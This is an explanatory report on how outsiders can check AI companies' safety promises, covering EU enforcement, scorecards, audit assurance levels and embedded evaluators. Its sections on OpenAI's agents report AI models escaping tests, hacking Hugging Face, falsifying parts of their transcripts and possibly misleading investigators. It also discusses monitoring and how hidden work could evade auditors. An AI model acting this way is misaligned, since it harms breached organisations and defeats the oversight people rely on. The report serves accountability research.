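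The August requests were probably binding, although Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Companies don't have to answer a "simple" request about an AI system, but these requests concerned models. According to Mondaq, they are legally binding, and the Commission can fine a model provider for ignoring a request or giving misleading answers.

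In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems. It later asked for more detail, including how the companies had changed their safety practices and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission received the replies on 24 November (KultureGeek, *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*).

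In early December, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not fined either company over the incidents.

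The companies may have a defence, because the act exempts some research and testing before release. A Commission official argued that the act doesn't apply during testing but does once a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Some lawyers think it applies only to models already on the market. If they are right, the signatories' promise in the Code to manage risks during development remains purely voluntary.

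### How much legal force the Code gains

The Code is voluntary and has gained only partial legal force. Under California's SB 53, a company violates the law by breaking its own framework, but in the EU the Commission has to show that the company breached the AI Act. A broken framework would be good evidence of a breach, especially if the company had relied on the framework to show compliance, but the company could argue that it reduced the risk in another way.

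The EU is stronger in other respects. Its regulator receives unredacted documents and can challenge both the standard a company set for itself and whether the company met it. A signatory that follows its own framework still falls short of the Code if the framework's risk levels are unjustifiable. The possible fines are also far larger, and the Commission can keep a model off the market.

These advantages depend on whether the AI Office uses its powers, and it may have too few people to do so. In June 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The experts who led drafting of the safety chapter had called for 100 staff in the safety unit alone, in a statement reproduced on Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

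The same experts assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, which would leave roughly three to eight safety staff per provider. A panel of 60 independent experts also supports the office, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. That may be enough people to read the reports and investigate a few serious cases, but the work will become harder if the 10^25 threshold covers hundreds of models, as the drafters warned it could.

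Critics also worry that the AI Office relies too heavily on what companies tell it. An open letter described by Uuk argues that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify them. The random test samples and outside evaluators' reports help, but companies still produce or arrange most of this evidence. The Commission's own evaluations would address the problem better, but it has not announced any.

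The Commission also has wide discretion over when to move from questions to penalties, and President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. The open letter calls for the Commission to use every step available, up to fines and removal from the market. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He argues that an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine. A lack of fines after four months is therefore weak evidence that the Commission is timid. The evidence would be stronger if the Commission confirmed serious breaches and still ordered no changes.

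Much of the Code's wording is vague, with terms such as "appropriate", "adequate" and "state of the art". The argument for flexibility in the Accord also applies here, and the Code does set exact deadlines for reports. But a company and the AI Office could disagree for months about whether a safeguard was "appropriate" while the model stayed on sale.

The objection that the act has been delayed applies less to its rules on models than to the rest of it. The 2026 amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, to December 2027 or later, but not the duties on models, which Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists among those already in force. The Commission had to wait a year before it could enforce those duties, but it sent its first requests about three weeks after that year ended.

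## Checking a promise from public information

Anyone can check part of a company's safety record without its permission by comparing its promises with what it has published. Wang and colleagues scored the sixteen signatories of the 2023 White House commitments this way. Outsiders can use the same method for other pledges, though it has weaknesses that many public scorecards share.

### How eight promises became thirty questions

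The 2023 text gives no test for when a company has done enough, so Wang and colleagues turned excerpts from it into their 30 yes-or-no indicators. The red-teaming promise became three questions: does the company attack its own models, does it bring in outside experts, and does the testing cover every danger the text lists? The public-reporting promise became seven questions, and the promise to reward people who find flaws became two.

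The scorers also wrote a criterion for each question and refined it when they disagreed about a score. To earn the point for internal red-teaming, for example, a company must distinguish it from external red-teaming and show that it covers misuse, social risks and national security. Salesforce reported 19 internal exercises but did not earn the point, because it had not published which risks they covered.

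Wang and colleagues took their evidence from the companies' own blog posts, technical reports, system cards and usage policies, up to the end of 2024. They ignored leaks, news reports and other researchers' findings. For questions about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They searched by hand, then used an AI search tool to look for documents they had missed, and read what it found.

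Two of the four authors separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question, recording a source and a quotation for each. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and all four authors discussed the rest. Scoring by coin toss would produce about 50% agreement, so many of the answers evidently depended on judgement. The authors attributed much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording.

The paper describes no stage at which companies could see their scores and object, but it gives a reason for every score, so companies and readers can dispute them afterwards. Some scores look disputable. For example, Google earned the point for reporting its model's limitations with a short section at the end of a technical report. OpenAI missed the same point because its system card for o1, though it discussed several safety challenges, did not describe the model's limitations comprehensively.

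### What the scores show

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83.3%), and Apple scored lowest, with 4 (13.3%). The detailed scores give an average of 53.3%, although some online abstracts of the paper still give 52% and the abstract of the final version gives 54%.

| Commitment | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and other proof of origin | 4 | 92% |
| Public reports on models | 7 | 64% |
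| Research on social risks | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for finding flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Securing model weights | 3 | 23% |

The abstract gives an average score of 17% for securing model weights and says that 11 companies scored zero, while the table of scores shows 23% and 10 companies. The difference comes from Palantir, which is a zero in the abstract but gets full marks by default in the table because, as far as the authors know, it doesn't develop frontier models. It would make more sense to leave Palantir out, which gives an average of 18% for the other 15 companies, with 10 on zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest among those 15, with two points out of three.

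Default marks also explain much of the 92% for watermarks. Eight companies earned all four points because their flagship models don't produce sound or images to watermark. The other eight averaged about 84%, even though Apple scored zero. Half of Palantir's 14 points came from promises that didn't apply to it. Without those promises, its score falls from 47% to 30% (7 of 23 points).

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues doubt that the extra two months made much difference, since both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off. They suggest the commitments suited the first group's business better. The first group also includes all six members of the Frontier Model Forum, who averaged 74.4%. Inflection, the only July signatory outside the forum, scored 36.7%, below the September average.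 Signing early therefore doesn't seem to have made a company more likely to document its work.

All sixteen companies earned the point for describing what their models can do, which also helps sell the models, but none earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

### A high score with one promise missing

A company's total score can hide a zero on an entire commitment. Anthropic earned 24 of 30 points, the second-highest score, but none for the eighth commitment, which concerns society's greatest challenges. Wang and colleagues found that its courses on using its Claude models were not aimed at students or workers in general, and decided that a project in which 1,000 Americans helped draft principles for an AI system had not taught the public about AI. Anthropic missed only three other points. If it had earned one of them, such as the point for research on privacy, it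 would have matched OpenAI's 25 points while still scoring zero on the eighth commitment.

This can happen because the total counts questions, and some commitments have more questions than others. Public reporting makes up 7 of the 30 points, so it counts for 23% of the total, while rewards for finding flaws count for 7%. The White House text doesn't say that one promise matters more than three times as much as the other. If each commitment counts for an eighth of the total, the order changes slightly:

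| Company | Points out of 30 | Score by points | Score with equal commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83% | 85% |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80% | 77% |
| Google | 23 | 77% | 72% |
| Microsoft | 22 | 73% | 74% |
| Amazon | 20 | 67% | 61% |
| Meta | 20 | 67% | 63% |

If each commitment counts equally, Microsoft overtakes Google, mostly because Microsoft earned both points for rewarding people who find flaws and Google earned one. Each of those points is then worth 6.25% of the total instead of 3.3%. Meta, which had tied with Amazon, also moves ahead of it.

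Equal weighting isn't obviously fairer, because it treats a promise to support cancer research as equal to a promise to test for weapons risks. It is more useful to cite the score for the promise in question than the overall score. Someone worried about the theft of model weights learns very little from Google's overall 77%, but more from the one point out of three that Google earned on security.

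### Silence and false claims

The method measures disclosure, so a company that keeps a promise but publishes no evidence of it scores zero. The company may have a good reason not to publish. A detailed account of how it guards its model weights could help someone steal them. Companies may also be unable to publish information they shared with governments or one another in confidence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

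A specific but false claim, on the other hand, can earn full marks. OpenAI got the point for restricting access to model weights because it had described an internal tool, AccessManager, that controls who can reach sensitive resources. If half its engineers had permanent exemptions from the tool, OpenAI's score would be the same, because the point depends on the description. There is no evidence of such exemptions, but nobody scoring from public documents could rule them out.

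The scorers rejected claims that were vague or beside the point. Meta said it had met the promise on information sharing by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues gave no credit because they were looking for information beyond what was already public. Salesforce claimed credit for a bug bounty without specifying that it covered the company's AI systems. Careful reading can catch claims like these, but not a lie that is well written and relevant.

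Companies could also earn a point while doing something that worked against the promise. Meta got credit on protecting children for partnering with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Wang and colleagues say they credited any constructive step because the promise doesn't define what protecting children requires.

The paper gives three reasons for relying on disclosure. First, the companies made these promises in public and have spoken in favour of transparency, so it is fair to ask them for public proof. Second, using only the companies' own documents treats them equally, since each controls what it publishes. Third, at least one company had published enough to satisfy each of the three security questions, which suggests that the others could disclose more without helping thieves.

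This is a good argument that companies ought to disclose more, but the scores still don't measure whether companies kept their promises. The 53% score is best read as the share of the pledge that the average company could document at the end of 2024. It would be wrong to cite it as evidence that companies broke half their promises, or to cite OpenAI's 83% as proof that it kept most of its own.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges require a public report, perhaps six months after signing, on what each company did about each promise. They praise a page on which Anthropic listed its commitments next to its actions. If every signatory kept such a page, scorers would have less reason to treat silence as failure, though they would still rely on the companies' word.

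### Other ways to check from outside

When a company hasn't said publicly whether it kept a promise, outsiders can ask it. In December 2024 the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute at New York University, emailed Amazon for a statement on its progress towards the White House commitments and a separate accord on elections, giving it about four weeks to reply. MIT Technology Review had asked the first seven signatories of the White House commitments similar questions that summer, and all except Inflection answered. A reply can correct a mistake or point to a document the researcher missed, but it's still the company's own account, and some companies may not reply.

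A year after the pledges, independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. For instance, Google, Microsoft and Meta paid people who found certain flaws, but their programmes excluded jailbreaks and other important safety problems. The relevant commitment was so vague that even these programmes arguably satisfied it.

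Stein-Perlman said that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues recorded that it included them, citing an OpenAI page from 2023, and gave OpenAI both points for bounties. The findings may differ because the programme changed between the two checks or because the reviewers read its terms differently. Anyone relying on either finding would need to check the terms that applied on the date in question.

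The Seoul commitments are easier to check in one respect, because signatories promised to publish a safety framework by a deadline, the February 2025 summit in France. Of the six signatories with no framework on METR's list, MiniMax and 01.AI had signed only days before the summit, so missing the deadline is weak evidence against them. xAI had only its draft by then, and the Seoul text leaves unclear whether a draft counts. If it doesn't, xAI's final framework was six months late.

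A company with no entry on such a list may still have a framework. Mistral, for example, has signed the EU's Code of Practice, so the AI Office may hold a framework that the public can't see. But the companies promised in Seoul to publish their frameworks, so a confidential one wouldn't satisfy that promise.

Outsiders can check for late safety reports in the same way, using the model's release date, the report's publication date and a deadline. The 2023 text sets no deadline, so publishing a report a month after the model may be poor practice without breaking that promise. California law now requires large developers to publish their reports when they release a model, so the same delay is much more serious for them.

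### The AI Safety Index

The best-known scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), grades nine companies on far more than their promises. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, seven researchers and governance experts assessed the companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for threats to humanity's survival), governance and accountability, and information sharing.

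No company got an A in any area of the 2026 AI Safety Index. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66), followed by OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) with a C each, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades.

The index isn't based on public information alone, because the reviewers also used companies' answers to a survey. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer. Three of those four failed, and all five companies that answered passed. Careless companies may be less willing to fill in surveys, but not answering may also have lowered a company's grade. In the previous edition, five of the eight companies answered, according to Fortune (2025).

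Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index wasn't suited to the way it develops models, which users can download and modify. The objection has some merit, since a company can't monitor or withdraw a model once people have their own copies. But a developer of open models can still assess risks before release and publish a framework, so the objection doesn't explain why Mistral should score badly in those areas. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey.

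A low grade on the index doesn't show that a company broke a promise. The reviewers also criticised companies for taking on military work and for lacking an adequate plan to control AI as capable as humans, regardless of what the companies had promised. eWeek notes that the grades don't certify how safely any particular model performs. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the most useful finding for checking promises, which is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Readers can test that finding by comparing old and new versions of the companies' policies.

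### Which lapses outsiders can find

Outsiders have found several lapses or alleged lapses, but others became public only because someone with inside knowledge spoke up.

| What happened, or allegedly happened | Who brought it to light | The company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic removed several 2023 commitments from its website | The Midas Project, an outside group | It still intended to honour them |
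| Meta and Microsoft did not appear to test whether models could copy themselves | Stein-Perlman | Meta said it tested for autonomous hacking, a possible precursor. Transformer gives no reply from Microsoft |
| OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without protections that its framework required | The Midas Project | The framework required them only for models that could also work independently for long periods |
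| OpenAI rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o into one week | A whistleblower, through the Washington Post | Transformer gives no reply |

The outsiders found missing pages, gaps in published lists of tests, and apparent conflicts between a company's rules and its account of a release, all of which were visible from outside. Meta's reply shows why it's worth asking the company as well. Meta's documents reported no specific test for self-replication, which the 2023 text names, and the reply confirmed that Meta had not run one. It also explained why Meta thought its other tests were relevant.

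An outsider could not have learned from public documents how long OpenAI spent testing GPT-4o. The whistleblower told the Washington Post that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe, and said, "We basically failed at the process." Even if this account is accurate, it may not describe a breach, because the White House text sets no minimum time for testing. But it would matter a great deal to anyone judging the quality of the tests.

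Wang and colleagues did not account for this episode in their scores. They gave OpenAI full marks for red-teaming based on its documents about o1, a later model, and their rules excluded newspaper reports. The score is consistent with their criteria, since OpenAI had published the evidence they asked for. But under those criteria, a company can rush the tests of one important model and still get a perfect score for testing.

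Incidents can be just as hard to see from outside. OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face hack became public because OpenAI disclosed it. The victim of a hack may notice that something is wrong, but a researcher reading safety frameworks would have no reason to suspect a hack.

Public evidence is therefore much better at showing that a company failed to publish something than that it did the work properly. Grant Fergusson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a digital rights group, told Transformer that when companies claim to have red-teamed their models thoroughly, outsiders don't know the results or exactly what the companies were testing for. Finding out requires seeing the test records and questioning the people who ran the tests.

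## Auditing with access to the company

Hardly anyone has audited an AI company from the inside, so auditors have no settled method to follow. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out how such audits could work. Their co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models and could get more work if companies adopted the proposal.

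### The steps of an audit

In the order in which an auditor would follow them, the recommendations come to seven steps:

1. The auditor and the company write down the claim to check and the standard to check it against, such as the company's own framework, a law or good industry practice. The auditor should decide how to measure compliance, because a company that picks the measure can pick one it will pass.
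2. They agree what the auditor may examine, how it may store and use the material, and who settles disputes. Brundage and colleagues want independent mediation, so that a company can't stall an audit by arguing over access.
3. The auditor gathers risk assessments, incident reports, meeting notes, records of decisions and test results. It interviews staff to verify the documents and to learn about things nobody wrote down.
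4. It checks a sample for itself, for instance by repeating some of the company's tests or picking log entries at random. The company shouldn't be able to watch the tests, or it could prepare for the same ones next time.
5. The company reads the draft and points out errors of fact, but it has no say over the conclusions.
6. The auditor reports its conclusion, its reasoning, what it covered and how confident it is. The board gets the full report, and the public may get a redacted one. If the company refused access without a good reason, the auditor should count that against it, as financial auditors do.
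7. The auditor states what would make the conclusion out of date.

Audit findings go out of date faster for AI than for most subjects because companies change their models so often. A finding about how directors approve releases might hold for a year, but one about a public model could be out of date next week if the company gives that model a new tool. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to review governance once or twice a year, look again after a major release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring for settings that change daily.

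### Why auditors need to look beyond the model

Developers run many models at once, including internal tools with more permissions than the public product and special versions for particular customers. An auditor who examined only the best-known model could accurately give it a good report and still miss the company's most dangerous one.

The parts of a system can be safer or riskier together than separately. A model with worrying abilities may pose little risk if it is behind strong controls. A model that behaves well in a chat may cause harm once it can carry out long tasks with other software. Strong security on the public product does little to protect the model if a thief can copy it from a poorly protected training system.

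Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine computing hardware and governance as well as models. Records of computing use can reveal a training run that the company did not disclose. Governance records show who had the power to stop a release and what they knew when they approved it.

Auditors need access to the company because many published commitments concern what its staff and directors do. For example, auditors can't tell from testing a model whether the board received a report on time.

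### The four assurance levels

An assurance level is how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, given what the auditor saw and what they took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels. Audits at the lower two can find mistakes and carelessness, but only audits at the upper two are meant to detect deliberate deception by the company.

**Level 1, limited assurance.** The auditor spends a few weeks, or at most a few months, on one system. It can test several versions of the model, read a limited number of internal documents about it and interview key staff. It takes the company's statements largely at face value, including its account of how it trained the model. The auditor can conclude that it found no glaring problem in that system during that time. It can say little about the rest of the company, and its conclusion goes out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues very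 roughly estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000.

A **Level 2** audit provides moderate assurance. It takes months and covers company practices as well as one or more systems. The auditor reads unredacted safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, along with samples of logs, records of computing use, decisions and past incidents. It also interviews staff from several departments, repeats some of the company's tests and confirms that the model it examined is the one in use. The auditor bases its conclusions mainly on this direct evidence, but assumes that its samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving it. It could conclude, for example, that the company followed its release procedure for a particular model, but it would probably miss a secret training run. The estimated cost is $1 million or more, about the same as California's maximum fine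 for one violation.

At **Level 3 (high assurance)**, the lead auditor stays for several years and may examine any system, process or decision. It has full access to the models' internal workings, can interview all relevant staff, and monitors training and deployment continuously. It still has to trust that its monitoring tools work and that at least one of the auditors is honest and competent. It could conclude that the company has not carried out any undisclosed training run above an agreed size.

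At **Level 4, very high assurance**, the auditor assumes that the company will cheat if it can. Several independently chosen teams inspect sites without warning and check both the hardware and records designed to reveal tampering. Their conclusion would hold even if the company tried to deceive them, though they still have to trust that nobody has invented a completely new way to evade them and that well-studied encryption has no unknown flaw. Brundage and colleagues compare this to verifying an arms control treaty, and suggest that the United States and China might need it to check an agreement on AI safety.

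The top two levels aren't yet feasible because some of the tools and institutions they need don't exist. Level 3 depends on accounting for computing power well enough to expose hidden work, which is technically difficult. It also requires accredited auditors, a body to inspect their work, and funding that doesn't come from the audited company. Level 4 needs reliable ways to verify hardware, and probably government involvement. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system for evaluating models without exposing either side's secrets, but only on small models not in commercial use.

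In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon, though they called both dates uncertain. They recommended level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

### One promise at levels 1 and 2

Suppose a company promises to monitor whether its models access technical systems in unintended ways, a subject the White House Accord also covers. The promise doesn't specify which models, or whether they include models in training. The auditor and the company might agree on this claim: "From 1 July to 30 September, we monitored every model that could use outside tools, including models in training, and investigated every alert within the time our policy allows." The auditor would then use the company's monitoring policy as the standard.

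| Question | Evidence at level 1 | Evidence at level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Which models did the policy cover? | The company's list and a signed statement that it is complete | The list, compared with records of computing use and interviews in several departments |
| Was the monitoring on? | Summary records for one model | Original logs for a sample that the auditor chose, including internal models |
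| Did staff act on alerts? | The number of alerts and an interview with the person in charge | Individual alerts, followed from the first record to the final decision |
| Did anyone switch it off? | The company's written answer | The record of exceptions, who approved them and the minutes of relevant meetings |
| Did it miss anything? | The company's list of known incidents | Incident files, including cases that a victim or employee noticed first |

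At level 1, an auditor could sign this statement: "In four weeks we found no evidence that the company failed to monitor Model A as its policy requires, but we relied on the company's summaries and did not examine its other models."

At level 2, it could sign a much more specific statement: "Original records show that the company monitored 58 of the 60 model runs we selected and investigated the alerts on time. It left the other two unmonitored for three days without the approval its policy requires. We cannot rule out that some runs are missing from the company's records."

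A sample like this is more likely to reveal widespread neglect than a single lapse. Suppose the company had 400 runs that quarter and the auditor picked 60 at random. If 18 of the 400 had gone unmonitored, the sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only one had, the chance would be 15%. A single unmonitored run could cause a serious incident, so the auditor should also deliberately select the runs with the most capable models and the widest permissions.

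Neither sentence establishes that the monitoring policy is a good one. To assess that, the auditor would need a different standard.

### What outside evaluators have done so far

Much of the outside work at AI companies is testing models before release. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version with fewer restrictions, the model's raw reasoning, and updated answers to a questionnaire about key claims. This is roughly the access Brundage and colleagues expect at level 1. But METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. That requirement goes well beyond correcting factual errors, because the company could block publication entirely.

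Test results may also fail to predict how a model behaves outside the tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to ensure that results are very informative beyond the settings tested.

Reviews of a company's own safety analysis come closer to an audit. METR reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, and Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first level 1 audits. METR has since done several reviews of the company's Risk Reports, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

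The yearly compliance review in Anthropic's policy covers only procedure, but it could give fairly strong assurance about it. The review's conclusion could approach level 2 if the reviewer reads the original approvals and interviews the people who gave them, but it reaches level 1 at best if the reviewer relies on a summary from Anthropic. Anthropic could accurately call either a third-party review, so readers need to know what the reviewer saw.

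### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, METR called for a more systematic response to such incidents. According to The Decoder, it wanted companies to log them and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. OpenAI brought METR into its ongoing investigation, and the two agreed terms on 29 July.

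Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe those terms in detail. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, was a contractor for METR. They took no payment from OpenAI but used free access to its models worth about $400,000. They spent six days at the company over three visits. OpenAI set the period they would cover and agreed with them on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had proposed publicly. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour.

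OpenAI gave the researchers about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The researchers also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could ask for more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had shut down and made unavailable to its own researchers too.

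The team's first set of transcripts shows why an auditor should ask who chose the sample. For the first two visits, the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The team reported that this search left gaps, and for the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. The team then drew 100 messages at random, tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it, and estimated from the results that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. An auditor could use the same method to check whether a company's alert records are complete.

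There was still a good deal that the team couldn't verify:

- OpenAI stated that the transcripts were unredacted. The researchers saw no sign otherwise but had to take its word.
- Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The cases the team found were small, but it could have missed better ones.
- The researchers couldn't read everything, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had also taken part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it misled them.

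The agreed scope excluded several important subjects, including whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how far the security breach went, and whether the company's planned fixes were adequate.

Wijk and colleagues set out to establish what the agents did and why, so they had no standard to audit OpenAI against and no reason to check whether it had kept a promise. Their findings can't show whether the company had the safeguards that its critics believe its Preparedness Framework required. The team saw more of this one incident than a level 1 auditor normally would, but six days of work on it falls far short of level 2.

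OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but the researchers could describe the terms of their work and say whether important material was missing. They stated that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. They also revised the report's emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI, which goes beyond correcting facts. They stand by their conclusions, but admit that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. Other evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill for access will face the same pressure, whether or not they disclose it.

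### What came of the promises on embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and then Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to host embedded evaluators. These are outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Both companies have since started hosting them, on quite different terms.

Anthropic first chose Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already ran a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes. On 15 October, Anthropic announced a more independent arrangement with METR. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information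 with them as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Other evaluators get less access. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, for example, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI announced four embedded assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table combines their terms with METR's at Anthropic.

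| Evaluator and host | What it examines | How long | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No end date reported | Its own assessments, without prior approval but with some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months | Two reports, with redactions of confidential material |
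| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training based on rewards | None reported | None reported |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour | Six weeks | Findings, except results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers | None reported | Some findings as the work goes on |

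METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, gives an early result from Anthropic. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know where the gaps are.

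METR also writes that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from that post. That right is much broader than the terms reported in October, which listed categories such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR may have done the assessment under a separate agreement, but anyone citing "employee-level access" should check which terms applied to the report they are citing.

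OpenAI's programme drew more criticism, mainly for how it handles staff. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI also approves the members of the assessors' teams in many cases, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

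OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak with other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Under its terms, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless it confirms the information independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. The terms also give Apollo some protection. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report that, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

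Employees may still hesitate to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*), which OpenAI disputed. Either way, the dismissals could make remaining staff more cautious in interviews.

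The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is the most important criticism for anyone checking a company's promises. The published descriptions support this. Apollo has fixed four claims in advance, as a good auditor would, but they concern the models and how OpenAI trains and monitors them, not whether OpenAI follows its framework. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, which could resemble the worked example above, but they haven't settled its scope.

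OpenAI nonetheless counts the programme towards its commitments under the Accord, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. This may be fair, since the Accord asks only for an assessment of a company's controls. The programme is harder to reconcile with Altman's pledge of access similar to an employee's. The two pilots with a stated length are too recent to judge by their results. Transluce's six-week pilot, announced on 13 November in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, will last until at least Christmas, and Apollo's four-month pilot will run into March 2027.

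### Secrecy, security and speed

Companies worry that evaluators will take valuable secrets to their rivals. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two anonymous sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. One of them said the talks also covered having employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

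The worry about exposing secrets is reasonable, because a detail about training can be both valuable to a competitor and essential for judging the risk. Companies already handle a similar problem in mergers, where a small "clean team" reads sensitive documents and stays out of decisions in which it could misuse them. Barring auditors from working at two developers at once would also protect secrets, but it would make it harder for them to compare companies' practices. Having employees watch evaluators seems worse, since people may speak less freely with a colleague in the room.

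If a company redacts evidence, readers have to rely more on the auditor's judgement. This is safer if the auditor is allowed to say how much the missing evidence mattered and whether it agrees with the redaction. According to UA.News, METR has both rights at Anthropic.

The security objection is that every extra person with access gives thieves another possible way in. Outside testing can also go wrong. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models had gone beyond their intended boundaries during tests by two outside partners. But similar incidents happened in the companies' own tests, so keeping evaluators out wouldn't solve that problem. Companies can reduce the risk of theft by having auditors work on site, on monitored company devices. Auditors can also often check a promise without running a dangerous test. In the monitoring example, most of the level 2 evidence is logs, approvals and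 minutes, which an auditor can read without taking copies.

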